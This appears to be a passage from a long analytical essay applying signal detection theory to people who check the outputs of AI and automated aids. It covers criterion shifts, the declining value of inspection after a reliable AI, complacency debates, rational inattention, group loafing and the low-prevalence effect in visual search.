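Arithmetic explains much of this irony. Suppose a checker has a d′ of 2, is 84% accurate alone, and always moves c by 0.5 towards the aid's verdict. With the 60% aid, the best shift is only 0.2, but the checker is still 84% accurate, one percentage point below the best possible. With the 96% aid, the best shift is 1.6, and the checker is 92% accurate, whereas the best policy would give 97% and copying the aid would give 96%. Near-optimal use of a poor aid is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, since this checker could ignore the aid completely and be only half a percentage point below the best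 possible.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes a further experiment, with 127 people, that varied both the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task. People fell short of the best policy in every condition, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The effect of difficulty also fits the formula. With a 93% aid, someone with a d′ of 3 should move c by about 0.9, while someone with a d′ of 1 should move it by 2.6. People with a lower d′ need to rely on the aid more, so they have to move c further, and they evidently don't move it far enough.

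These results count against the idea that people naturally surrender their judgement to a reliable machine. After a "no error" verdict, participants should have required stronger evidence before reporting an error than they did, and a manager who wanted better decisions would have had to ask them to report fewer. But the experiments barely tested effort, because each image stayed on the screen until the person answered, there was nothing else to do, and half of the images belonged to each category. A person can give an aid's verdict too little weight and still look at the items less carefully than they should.

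People show the same reluctance with a system that makes almost no mistakes. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked 110 people in London whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Sixteen of the 160 pairs showed different people. Participants judged each pair first unaided and then with the output of a face-recognition system, which they had read was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The system was right on every pair, and no participant did as well. If a system is right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of pair, its verdict of "match" raises the odds of a match from 9 to 1 to about 9,000 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, practically nothing an ordinary person sees in two photographs could justify disagreeing with that verdict.

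Some participants saw the system's similarity score and others only its verdict. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict shifted towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Mueller and colleagues also describe five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock with a system that was over 90% accurate and did make errors. People failed to catch those errors and also overturned many of the system's correct decisions. People working with the system did far worse on average than the system alone.

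What people know about an aid's mistakes also affects their criterion. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for mines in sonar images with an aid whose d′ stayed at 2. In one setting the aid raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. In the other it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. People who weren't told about the change became more lenient with the second setting, and their c fell from 1.12 to 1.01. Among those who were told, c fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is between 2 and 3, the best policy would lower the overall criterion by about 0.05 or less, so the informed group came closer to the right adjustment.

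### Grouping trials by whether the AI was right

Researchers who want to know whether people catch an AI's mistakes often separate the trials on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. Mueller and colleagues cite a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people did better when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Accuracy will differ in this way whenever people take any notice of the AI. If researchers then compute sensitivity (d′) for each group of trials, a change of criterion will look like a change in sensitivity.

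The reason is that a checker never knows whether the AI is right, only what its verdict is. Suppose the checker uses c₁ after "error" and a higher c₂ after "no error", with the same true d′ throughout. When the AI is right, every faulty item comes with the verdict "error" and every correct item with "no error". The hits come from the lenient criterion and the false alarms from the strict one, so

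z(H) − z(F) = (d′/2 − c₁) − (−d′/2 − c₂) = d′ + (c₂ − c₁)

When the AI is wrong, it marks faulty items "no error" and correct items "error". The person then applies the strict criterion (c₂) to the faulty items and the lenient one (c₁) to the correct items, so the sensitivity calculated from their hits and false alarms is d′ − (c₂ − c₁).

Here is the effect for a checker with a true d′ of 2.2 and the criteria that Bartlett and McCarley estimated, −0.54 and 0.60.

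| Trials included | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Computed d′ | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict was "error" | 95% | 29% | 2.20 | −0.54 |
| AI's verdict was "no error" | 69% | 4% | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| AI was right | 95% | 4% | 3.34 | 0.03 |
| AI was wrong | 69% | 29% | 1.06 | 0.03 |

Grouping trials by the AI's verdict recovers the checker's true sensitivity and criteria. Grouping them by whether the AI was correct makes the checker seem three times as sensitive when the AI is right as when it is wrong, and it gives identical values of c, which hides the shift in criterion that caused the difference. A checker who used the aid as well as possible, with criteria of −1.2 and 1.2, would look even worse, with a computed d′ of −0.2 on AI-wrong trials, which is below chance. A researcher might conclude that the AI had left this person unable to recognise its errors, when the person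 could recognise them as well as before and had good reason to let many of them stand.

### Boxes on mammograms

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reported a pattern that resembles this artefact. People with no medical training searched mammograms for cancers that Kunar had pasted into one image in ten, while a detection system drew red boxes around suspicious areas. In two experiments with 20 people each, d′ was highest when the system was correct, lower when there was no box, and lowest when the box was in the wrong place. Kunar concluded that correct boxes helped people tell cancers from normal tissue.

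To see whether a change of criterion could produce this order, we need the design. Each person saw 1,000 images in each condition.

| Image | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 without | – | 225 | 675 |

Kunar reports three values of d′ but used only two kinds of images without a cancer, so the value for correct boxes must share its false-alarm rate with another condition. Kunar describes the unmarked normal images as "correct", which suggests that they were paired with the correctly marked cancers. If so, the hits came from images with a box and the false alarms from images without one. If people used a more lenient criterion whenever they saw a box, the computed d′ for correct boxes would be too high by the difference between the two criteria.

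The d′ values for misplaced boxes and for no box don't have this problem. The first compares cancer images that had misplaced boxes with normal images that had boxes, and the second compares cancer and normal images without boxes. A change of criterion alone therefore predicts a high d′ for correct boxes and equal, lower values for the other two conditions. It can't explain why misplaced boxes gave a lower d′ than no box.

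The miss rates are stronger evidence because they involve no false alarms. People missed fewer cancers when the box was on the cancer than when it was elsewhere in the image. They saw a box in both cases, so a criterion that depended only on the presence of a box would have given equal miss rates. A correct box shows people where to look, and a misplaced one may draw their search away from the cancer. Kunar also points out that people answered only "present" or "absent". Someone who mistook healthy tissue inside a misplaced box for a cancer would have scored a hit, so true detection in that condition may have been worse than it appears. The artefact may have exaggerated the benefit of correct boxes, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

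The criteria people used look quite reasonable given the odds. People were strictest with no box, less strict with a misplaced box, and most lenient with a correct one. Without a box, the odds against a cancer were 675 to 20, or about 34 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 across all the images. With a box, they were 225 to 80, or about 3 to 1. For someone who had inspected the box and was sure it held no cancer, they were 225 to 20, or about 11 to 1. The best policy would put the three criteria in the same order as Kunar found. People received no feedback during the experiment, but they knew that a box was likely to mark any cancer that was present.

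Kunar attributes the high miss rates without a correct box to over-reliance, but a sound policy would produce some of those misses at 34 to 1. The 2022 experiments had no condition without the detection system, so they can't show how the same people would have done alone. When people in the first experiment could choose to see the boxes after giving an initial answer, they did so on only 34% of trials, which is evidence against a general eagerness to hand over the task.

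*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a later set of experiments that repeated much of this design, including the two kinds of normal image. The first experiment, in which half of the images contained a mass, produced the same order of d′. This makes the pattern more credible, but the size of the benefit from correct boxes is still in doubt.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, avoided the problem by grouping trials according to the system's verdict. They replaced the boxes with a written message, such as "Cancer Present", so there was no marked location to guide or mislead the search. Across four experiments with 152 people, the message had a large effect on the criterion and no significant overall effect on d′. The difference in d′ between the two verdicts varied with the wording of the message and with whether a message appeared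 on every image, so sensitivity may not have been entirely constant.

Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as the difference in error rates between images the system flagged and images it did not. People missed more cancers on unflagged images overall, though not in one of the four experiments, and raised more false alarms on flagged ones. But the best policy also produces such differences. The system flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so the odds against a cancer are 4.5 to 1 with a flag and 18 to 1 without. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal checker with a d′ of 2 will miss 9% of the flagged cancers and 26% of the unflagged ones. By this measure the checker over-relies on the system by 17 percentage points, yet changing its thresholds to close the gap would increase the expected loss.

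## When checking less often is the best policy

A good criterion makes the most of evidence the checker already has, but getting that evidence takes time and attention. Once a reliable AI has passed an item, checking it may no longer be worth the effort.

### The value of a check

The value of a check is the expected loss that inspecting one item prevents, not counting the effort it takes. We calculate it by comparing the best a checker can do after looking with the best they can do without looking.

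A checker who doesn't look at an item must still accept or report it. For someone working alone on the batch of 1,000, either choice loses an average of 0.9 units per item, because accepting carries a 10% chance of a 9-unit miss and reporting carries a 90% chance of a 1-unit false alarm. A checker with a d′ of 2 who looks misses 16% of the faulty items and reports 16% of the correct ones, for an average loss of 0.29 units. Each look therefore prevents an average loss of about 0.61 units.

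After the AI has passed an item, accepting it without looking leads to an average loss of only 10/910 × 9, or 0.099 units. A checker who looks and uses the best criterion catches 44% of the faults and raises false alarms on 1.6% of the correct items, which reduces the average loss to 0.071. Looking now saves only 0.028 units per item, 22 times less than before.

When the alternative is to accept the item, the value of a check is

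V = P(faulty) × H × cost of a miss − P(correct) × F × cost of a false alarm

The share of faulty items has fallen only ninefold, from 10% to 1.1%. The value of a check has fallen further because the checker now needs stronger evidence before reporting anything, and so catches a smaller share of the faults. This extra fall is larger for less able checkers.

| Checker's d′ | Value of a check alone | Value after the AI | Fall |
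|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.001 | about 340-fold |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.028 | 22-fold |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.064 | 12-fold |
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.099 | 9-fold |

These values assume that the checker adopts the right criterion, since looking with the old one would do more harm than good.

Suppose each look costs 0.05 units. A checker working alone should inspect everything, because each look saves 0.61 units. With the AI, inspecting all 910 items would cost 45.5 units and prevent a loss of about 25, so the best policy is to inspect nothing and accept the 90-unit loss from the ten remaining faults. If a unit is £10 and the checker's time costs £30 an hour, a look is worth up to about 12 minutes of that time without the AI and about 34 seconds with it.

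If the checker can't tell in advance which items are riskier, every look has the same value, so either all of them are worth taking or none are. That is why a ninefold fall in the error rate can justify giving up inspection completely. A small difference in the error rate can also change which policy is better. At 0.05 units a look, inspecting everything would be worthwhile if the AI had missed 15 faults instead of ten. One batch isn't enough to tell those two error rates apart reliably, but a wrong guess this close to the threshold loses little. With 15 missed faults, inspecting everything is better than inspecting nothing by only 1.4 units.

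If some items are riskier than others, the best policy is to check selectively. Suppose five of the ten remaining faults are in 100 unusually complicated invoices, and the other five are spread over the other 810. A check is worth 0.25 units on a complicated invoice and 0.011 on a simple one. Each check uses 0.05 units, so the checker should inspect the 100 complicated invoices and skip the rest. That is a tenth of the checks they would have made working alone.

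These figures treat every look as equally expensive and equally accurate, although a real checker might also choose a quicker and less accurate look.

### How often to look at a process that keeps running

Operators of aircraft and power stations have to keep deciding when to check each gauge again, because a gauge that was normal a minute ago may not be normal now. Engineers worked on this problem decades before current AI.

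Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, started from the idea that people look at an instrument to reduce their uncertainty about it, and that this uncertainty grows after each look. Someone who only wants to know whether a reading is within its limits faces one penalty for looking and another for a reading outside the limits. These penalties set a threshold probability, and the person should look again when the chance of an out-of-limits reading exceeds it.

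The rule for single items also applies over time. Suppose a look lowers the operator's payoff by 0.1 units but prevents a loss of 20 units if something has gone wrong. Looking is then worthwhile once the chance of a failure reaches 0.1/20, or 0.5%. If the process fails once in 1,000 minutes on average, that takes five minutes. If it fails once in 10,000 minutes, the operator can wait 50 minutes, so automation that is ten times more reliable justifies a tenth as many looks.

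That calculation assumes that a failure costs the same however long it lasts. If instead it costs *m* units for every minute until someone notices, and looks come every *T* minutes, a failure lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before the operator sees it. With a failure rate of λ per minute and a cost of *k* per look, the average cost per minute is

k/T + λmT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k/λm)

If each look means a loss of 0.1 units, failures occur once in 1,000 minutes on average, and an unnoticed failure loses 8 units a minute, the best interval between looks is again five minutes. If failures become ten times rarer, the best interval rises only to about 16 minutes, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate. The average delay before the operator notices a failure rises from 2.5 minutes to about 8. An observer who saw only the longer delays might call the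 operator complacent, although each interval is the best one for its failure rate.

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gives a more general procedure for choosing the interval between looks that maximises a supervisor's payoff. It uses preposterior analysis, which means working out before a look how much the result is likely to improve the next decision. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, explains the trade-off. A reading becomes a less useful guide to the present as time passes, but waiting longer spreads the payoff lost to each look over more time. The supervisor should look again when the remaining value of the last reading, minus the payoff lost to looking per unit of time, is highest.

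Moray also proposes measuring the loss from each check by what the person might miss elsewhere while making it. This matters for anyone who checks an AI alongside other work. In the square-root formula, if a second task makes that loss four times as large, the best interval between checks doubles, even though the automation is no more reliable.

Moray illustrates the problem with the eye movements of radar operators, recorded every second. The operators rarely looked at one information board, but about half of those looks lasted three seconds or more. This was probably because the board held a lot of information and was hard to read. During those seconds they could miss something important on the rest of the display. Moray argues that it may be better to accept errors on one source than to disrupt the schedule for watching the whole system.

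### Why even an ideal observer misses things

Senders and his co-authors also considered people who need to follow every movement of an instrument. By the sampling theorem, a result from communication engineering, reconstructing a signal that fluctuates at up to *W* cycles per second requires at least 2*W* readings per second. If a gauge fluctuates at up to 0.1 cycles per second, the observer must therefore look at it every five seconds. If each look lasts half a second, one gauge takes up 10% of the observer's time, and ten such gauges take up all of it.

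Well before that point, two gauges will sometimes need attention at once. Senders and colleagues treat attention as a single channel, so the second gauge has to wait, and a brief failure on it may end before the observer checks it. An observer with one source and no distractions is almost certain to detect a failure, but an observer with several unrelated sources will miss some even on the best schedule. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence that someone was checking too rarely.

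People can come fairly close to these schedules. In an experiment by Senders that Moray describes, participants watched four voltmeters that fluctuated at different speeds. At first their eye movements varied widely, and a beginner might go round the dials clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theory predicted, without being aware of it. Senders and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement in an earlier experiment was inevitable. All the signals had equal power and equal limits, so even people watching only for extreme readings had to look at each signal in proportion to its speed. Moray adds that the match may appear only when people are working near their capacity, because people with attention to spare adopt less efficient strategies.

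When people depart from the best schedule, they sometimes check too often. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had people predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each sample they took and for inaccurate predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when the best strategy called for them. They worked at their own pace on a single task, so the result may not apply to busy operators, but it is evidence against a general tendency to check as little as possible.

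Moray warns that when failures are very rare, operators may come to treat the low probability as zero and stop checking the source altogether, because looking never turns up anything and the habit goes unrewarded and dies out. An operator who should check every 50 minutes may then never check. This isn't loafing as defined here, because it can happen without a partner to share the blame or a wish to avoid work, but it isn't justified reliance either. Moray suggests that a computer could record which displays an operator has called up and prompt them to check any they have neglected.

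### Three tasks at once

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, with manual tracking, fuel management and system monitoring tasks. Automation handled the monitoring but sometimes missed a malfunction, which people were supposed to catch. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

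People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When system monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures regardless of the automation's reliability.

People with a single task detected failures almost perfectly, as we would expect if the only drawback of looking was that it took time from other tasks. Someone with nothing else to do loses little by watching, and the queue that Senders and his co-authors describe disappears. The result also rules out the idea that reliable automation had made people unable to recognise a failure.

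The gap between constant and variable automation is harder to justify, because both groups had the same other tasks. A low failure rate can't fully explain it, since some of the constant automation was unreliable throughout. If the 33% is an average of two equal groups, people with constantly unreliable automation caught at most 66% of its failures, even if those with constantly reliable automation caught none. People with variable automation caught 82%, although it failed less often than the constantly unreliable automation. If people had set their effort by the failure rate alone, those with the least reliable automation would have watched it most closely.

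One defence is that changing reliability gives people an extra reason to look, because they need to find out whether the automation is currently in a good or a bad period. People whose automation has constant reliability have less to learn once they have watched it for a while, which would fit the delay of about 20 minutes. But they still had failures to catch, and it is unclear whether the best policy would have missed two thirds of them.

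Detection rates can't show whether someone is checking too rarely. Suppose each failure stays visible for ten seconds. Someone who looks every 30 seconds will catch a third of the failures, and someone who looks every 12 seconds will catch five in six. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much looking more often would hurt the tracking and fuel tasks.

### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000. They hold that researchers can infer complacency only when someone samples a source less often than the optimal rate, however many signals the person misses. Moray later called people who sample at the optimal rate "eutactic" and those who sample more often "sceptical". So a person can be eutactic and still have a poor detection rate, or be complacent and miss nothing because nothing failed.

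In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further and called complacency a folk model, a familiar label that seems to explain behaviour but only replaces one vague term with another. According to Aerossurance, the definitions Innes-Jones collected link complacency with boredom, overconfidence, contentment and a low index of suspicion, none of which is easier to observe than complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that such explanations are almost impossible to refute. If the only sign of an operator's complacency is the failure they missed, no observation could count against complacency as the explanation.

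Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure them and use them to predict performance. Sheridan had also published the 1970 sampling procedure, the kind of tool Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to use.

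Dekker and Hollnagel are right about many uses of the word, especially in accident reports, where an investigator knows that something went wrong and works backwards. Their objection is much weaker against a claim that an operator looked at a gauge every two minutes when the best interval was one. Eye-tracking could refute that claim, as could a better estimate of the harm from looking too often or too rarely. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't explain why the operator looked too little. The operator may have misjudged the failure rate, found the other task more interesting, or looked less often because earlier checks had found nothing. Moray and Inagaki's test can therefore establish that someone looked too little, but not that they were loafing.

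The test is also hard to apply, because a researcher has to know the failure rate, how serious a missed failure is, and how much the other tasks suffer during each check. In a laboratory the experimenter can set all three, but participants have to know them too. Someone told only to do their best on every task may weigh the tasks differently from the experimenter and check at the best rate for those weights.

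### Two attempts to set the standard

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey directly measured how much people checked an automated aid. The aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs in a process-control simulation, and the 24 participants could call up system readings to verify a diagnosis before acting on it. The researchers compared the readings each person called up with those needed to verify the diagnosis fully, and treated any shortfall as complacency.

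People generally verified less than this standard required. Those who had seen the aid fail during training verified more than the others, but still not everything. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who verified least, though some people who verified incompletely avoided this mistake.

This measure avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised, because it can detect too little checking even when the aid is right. But its standard ignores the time checking takes, and complete verification is the best policy only if even the last reading is worth looking up. That may be true where a wrong repair could be disastrous. At 0.05 units a look, however, the best policy for the batch is to verify nothing, and a checker who followed it would count as totally complacent.

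Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) did include costs. Surprisingly, the optimal sampling strategy in their model of monitoring in a flight simulation was the same however reliable the automation was.

This result can hold when people have only a limited time to respond to each failure, though it seems to contradict the argument for justified reliance, since rarer failures ought to make looking less worthwhile. Suppose a person loses 400 units for each failure not corrected within five minutes, and 0.1 units for each look. Looking every five minutes catches every failure in time, so looking more often has no benefit. Looking every ten minutes halves the loss from looking but misses half of the failures. If looking is worthwhile at all, the best interval is therefore five minutes, whether the automation fails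 once in 1,000 minutes or once in 10,000. When failures are rarer than about one in 20,000 minutes, the best policy is never to look.

Making automation ten times more reliable can thus justify looking a tenth as often, about a third as often or as often as before, depending on how the harm from a failure builds up in a given job. Bagheri and Jamieson's result shouldn't be applied to an invoice checker, who usually has no five-minute window and can decide about each item separately. But it does weaken the case that people in flight simulations were right to watch reliable automation less, if the automation's failures were still common enough to be worth catching.

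### Under-used verdicts and missed failures

Two sets of experiments seem to conflict. In Bartlett and McCarley's tests with coloured dots, people gave a reliable aid's verdict too little weight and would have done better by copying it. In the flight simulation, people mostly did not watch constant automation and missed most of its failures. In their review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call the first problem disuse, or relying on automation too little, and the second misuse, or relying on it too much.

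The results for the dot-sorting aid and the flight automation could differ even if people trusted both equally. In the dot task, the image was already on the screen and people had no other task, so they got their own evidence with almost no effort and could go wrong only in how they weighed it. In the simulation, people had to take their attention off another task to get any evidence of a failure. Those who didn't look had nothing to weigh against the automation, so they missed the failure however little they trusted it.

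One mistaken belief can produce both patterns in the same person. Suppose a checker with a d′ of 2 thinks the AI missed 20 of the 100 faults in a batch, when it missed only ten. If the items are already in view, the checker will set c at 0.80 instead of 1.15 and raise about 32 false alarms instead of 14, which is under-use of the AI's verdict. Now suppose the checker is busy with other work, and each look takes 0.1 units of value away from that work. The checker thinks a look is worth only 0.078 units, and so inspects nothing. All ten faults get through, even though the checker thinks the AI is worse than it is. Skipping the inspection is still the right decision, because a look is actually worth only 0.028 units.

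The 1993 experiment partly fits this explanation, because people caught nearly all the failures when they had no other tasks. But its participants may also have looked less often than they should have. A direct test would have to use the same people and the same aid, and vary only how much effort it takes to see the evidence.

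## Why a fall in sensitivity does not prove loafing

A fall in sensitivity (d′) does not prove that a checker has stopped trying, even if a shift in the criterion alone would suggest a sensible adjustment to a lower error rate. Sensitivity depends partly on how long and how carefully someone looks, and a person who weighs effort against benefit may accept lower sensitivity once an AI has removed most of the errors. The earlier calculations left out this possibility because they let the checker choose only between a standard look and no look.

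### Choosing how long to look

Suppose that each moment of looking yields a separate piece of noisy evidence. With four times as many pieces, the total difference between faulty and correct items grows fourfold while the random noise only doubles, so d′ doubles. We can therefore write

d′ = 2√t

where t is the looking time in minutes. The checker has a d′ of 2 after one minute and 4 after four minutes.

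Some evidence suggests that extra time works like this. *Errors in visual search* (2024) concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that little except more time and attention may reduce such errors. But people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. For faults of that kind, the formula overstates the benefit of extra time, because d′ will stop rising however long the checker looks.

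Each minute of looking costs *k* units. For a checker working alone on the batch of 1,000, misses and false alarms carry equal weight, because 10% × 9 and 90% × 1 are both 0.9. The best criterion is zero, both error rates are Φ(−√t), and the total expected loss per item is

1.8 Φ(−√t) + kt

The checker should keep looking until another moment would cost as much as it saves, which happens when

0.9 φ(√t) / √t = k

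Here φ is the height of the bell curve. After the AI has passed an item, the best criterion is c = ln 10/d′, and the condition becomes

0.099 φ(d′/2 − c) / √t = k

This second condition only finds the best positive looking time, which the checker must still compare with not looking at all.

| Cost of a minute | Best time alone | d′ alone | Best time after the AI | d′ after the AI | Hit rate after the AI |
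|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 min | 4.7 | 3.4 min | 3.7 | 89% |
| 0.02 | 4.3 min | 4.2 | 2.3 min | 3.0 | 77% |
| 0.03 | 3.7 min | 3.8 | 1.6 min | 2.5 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 2.9 min | 3.4 | none | – | 0% |

At 0.02 units a minute, the best policy cuts looking time almost in half and lowers d′ from 4.2 to 3.0. The hit rate falls from 98% to 77%. Most of that drop comes from lost sensitivity, because the hit rate would have fallen only to 94% if the checker had kept a d′ of 4.2 and just moved the criterion. This checker would be judged to be loafing under the rule that a fall in sensitivity proves loafing, even though nobody in the same position could do better.

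A checker who kept looking for 4.3 minutes would catch more faults but would hardly benefit. Over the 910 items, the time spent looking would account for 78 units of loss and the remaining errors for about 10, a total of 88, compared with 90 for accepting everything unseen. Looking for 2.3 minutes reduces the total to 72.

The last row of the table differs in kind from the others. As the cost of a minute rises to about 0.03 units, the best looking time shrinks to about a minute and a half, then drops straight to zero. A brief look is nearly useless here because the evidence has to overcome odds of 90 to 1. A 15-second look gives the checker a d′ of 1, which is worth 0.001 units per item but costs 0.005 at 0.02 units a minute.

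So a d′ of 1 or 2 is never the best choice for these passed items, however valuable the checker's time is, and glancing at each one is a poor policy. I would be less confident of this in real work, where some faults are so obvious that a glance may catch them. An average can also mislead, because a checker who looks carefully at some items and skips the rest may appear to have glanced at all of them.

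### Attention as something to budget

Economists' models of *rational inattention* are a more general version of this idea. In these models, people choose what to find out as well as what to do, and getting information takes mental effort in proportion to how much it reduces their uncertainty. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023) applies such a model to a person who gets help from a machine. The machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and using it takes the person no mental effort.

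In the model without a machine, let μ be the chance that an item is faulty and λ the price of information, with a reward of 1 for each correct decision. Rearranging a formula from the proofs by Boyacı and his co-authors gives the share of items the person should report:

p = [μ(1 + e^(1/λ)) − 1] / [e^(1/λ) − 1]

If this comes out below 0 or above 1, the person should give the same answer every time without checking. For a busy checker whose e^(1/λ) is 9, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is between 10% and 90%. Within that range, the checker gives just enough attention to be right 90% of the time. For an unhurried checker with a value of 99, the range is 1% to 99% and the accuracy is 99%.

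In the model, a highly accurate machine can make people work harder, as an invented example shows. A batch of 1,000 items contains 50 faulty ones. At that 5% error rate, the busy checker inspects nothing and misses all 50. Then a machine certifies 800 of the items as correct and is never wrong about them. The other 200 contain all 50 faults, so their error rate is 25%, and the busy checker starts inspecting them. This checker now misses about 16 faults and raises about 4 false alarms. The unhurried checker was already inspecting everything, so the machine reduces that person's total effort by about 29%.

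The same numbers illustrate two more conclusions of *Human and Machine*. Machine input always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase one type of error, here the busy checker's false alarms. The machine can also lead people to put in more effort, specifically when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

For invoices that an AI has passed, the model instead implies less effort, because the AI leaves the checker more certain about each remaining item. The justified effort depends on how much uncertainty the AI leaves, which its accuracy alone doesn't determine. Two equally accurate systems could justify opposite changes in effort if one hands over nearly finished work and the other hands over many doubtful cases.

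Rational inattention also undermines the idea that sensitivity and criterion come from separate motives. The person chooses how much to learn with the final decision in mind, and that one choice determines both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The theory describes what people should do when attention is scarce, so it doesn't establish that any particular checker has allocated their attention well.

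### Less effort in larger groups

Robert Sorkin, Christopher Hays and Ryan West came close to observing loafing through signal detection in *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making* (2001). They compared groups making yes-or-no decisions in a visual detection task with a statistically ideal group. If members make independent errors and the group weighs their judgments perfectly, its d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. A group's efficiency is the square of the ratio of its actual d′ to this ideal d′.

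A group can fall short because its members detect signals less well than they could, or because it combines their judgments badly. Researchers can separate these causes by measuring efficiency. For example, four people who each have a d′ of 1 at full effort would ideally reach 2 as a group. Suppose each manages only 0.8 when they work together. Perfect pooling would then give 1.6, but the group reaches 1.5. The members' component is (1.6/2)², or 64%, and the pooling component is (1.5/1.6)², or 88%. Their product is the overall efficiency, 56%.

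Sorkin and his co-authors found that efficiency decreased as groups grew. They attributed this to members putting less effort into their own detection task, not to inefficiency in combining the members' reports. This is good evidence that people give up sensitivity when others share a task. It is harder to say whether they were wrong to do so, because the efficiency measure does not account for the effort that detection takes.

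If each member's d′ is 2√t after t minutes of looking and pooling is perfect, the group's d′ depends only on the members' total looking time. Suppose four people share a lone checker's task, and each minute of looking counts as a loss of 0.02 units. If the harm from errors is the same as before, the best total is still 4.3 minutes, or about 1.1 minutes each. Each member's d′ falls from 4.2 to 2.1, but the group's stays at 4.2. The group's efficiency is 25% relative to an ideal group in which everyone looks for 4.3 minutes. Reaching 100% would take another 13 minutes of work per item. That work would add a loss of 0.26 units and prevent a loss of 0.03.

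Members of Sorkin's groups earned money according to their group's accuracy, and payment of this kind gives each member a reason to do too little. If each of the four people gains as much from a correct group decision as the lone checker did, accuracy is worth four times as much to them together, and the best total rises to 6.7 minutes, or 1.7 each. But a member who thinks only of their own earnings ignores how another minute of checking would benefit the other three, so four such people stop at a total of 4.3 minutes.

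In this example, the cut from 4.3 minutes to 1.7 is sound, and the further cut to 1.1 is free riding. Sensitivity falls in larger groups in both cases, so an experimenter who saw only that fall could not tell which had occurred. To show loafing, the experimenter would need to know how steep the fall should have been, which means deciding how much added accuracy is worth a minute of effort. The example also favors the group by assuming that members' errors are independent. If members tend to make the same mistakes, pooling adds less, and the right amount of effort changes too.

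### Stopping early when targets are rare

People who search X-rays or luggage also decide how long to look. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts an earlier finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In real screening, the share is closer to 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that about three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer.

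Wolfe and Michael Van Wert explain this *low-prevalence effect* with two thresholds. The identification threshold is the evidence a person needs before calling something a target, much like the criterion. The quitting threshold is how long the person searches before answering that no target is there. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. Because they give up sooner, they leave part of the display unseen and miss any faults there.

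Whether it makes sense to quit a search partway through depends on the order in which people inspect the items. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes a model by Chun and Wolfe in which people first take in the whole display at once and rank the items, partly by how much they resemble the target. They then inspect the items one at a time from the top of the ranking, so the remaining items become less promising as the search goes on.

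Suppose that when a display contains a target, the target is in the most promising fifth 60% of the time and in the other fifths 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the time. If missing a target is 200 times as bad as having to search a fifth of the display, another fifth is worth searching when the chance of finding the target there is above 0.5%. When half of the displays contain a target, the chance is still 3.8% for the last fifth after the other four have turned up nothing, so the person should search everything. When 1% of the displays contain a target, the chance is 0.6% for the first fifth and 0.2% for the second, so the best policy is to stop after the first fifth and miss 40% of the targets.

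Eye-tracking studies confirm that incomplete search causes some misses. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists miss up to 30% of cancers, and that in more than a third of these cases they never looked at the area around the cancer. But the stakes in radiology are so high that ending a search early may well be a mistake there, even though cancers are rare.

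If early stopping were the main cause of the low-prevalence effect, measured sensitivity should fall. Suppose a searcher who looks at everything would catch 95% of targets with 1% false alarms. If that searcher looks at only 70% of each display, the rates become 66.5% and 0.7%, so d′ drops from 4.0 to 2.9 and c rises from 0.3 to 1.0. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no such drop. When targets were rare, people's criteria were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, but d′ differed by only 0.13, which could easily have been chance.

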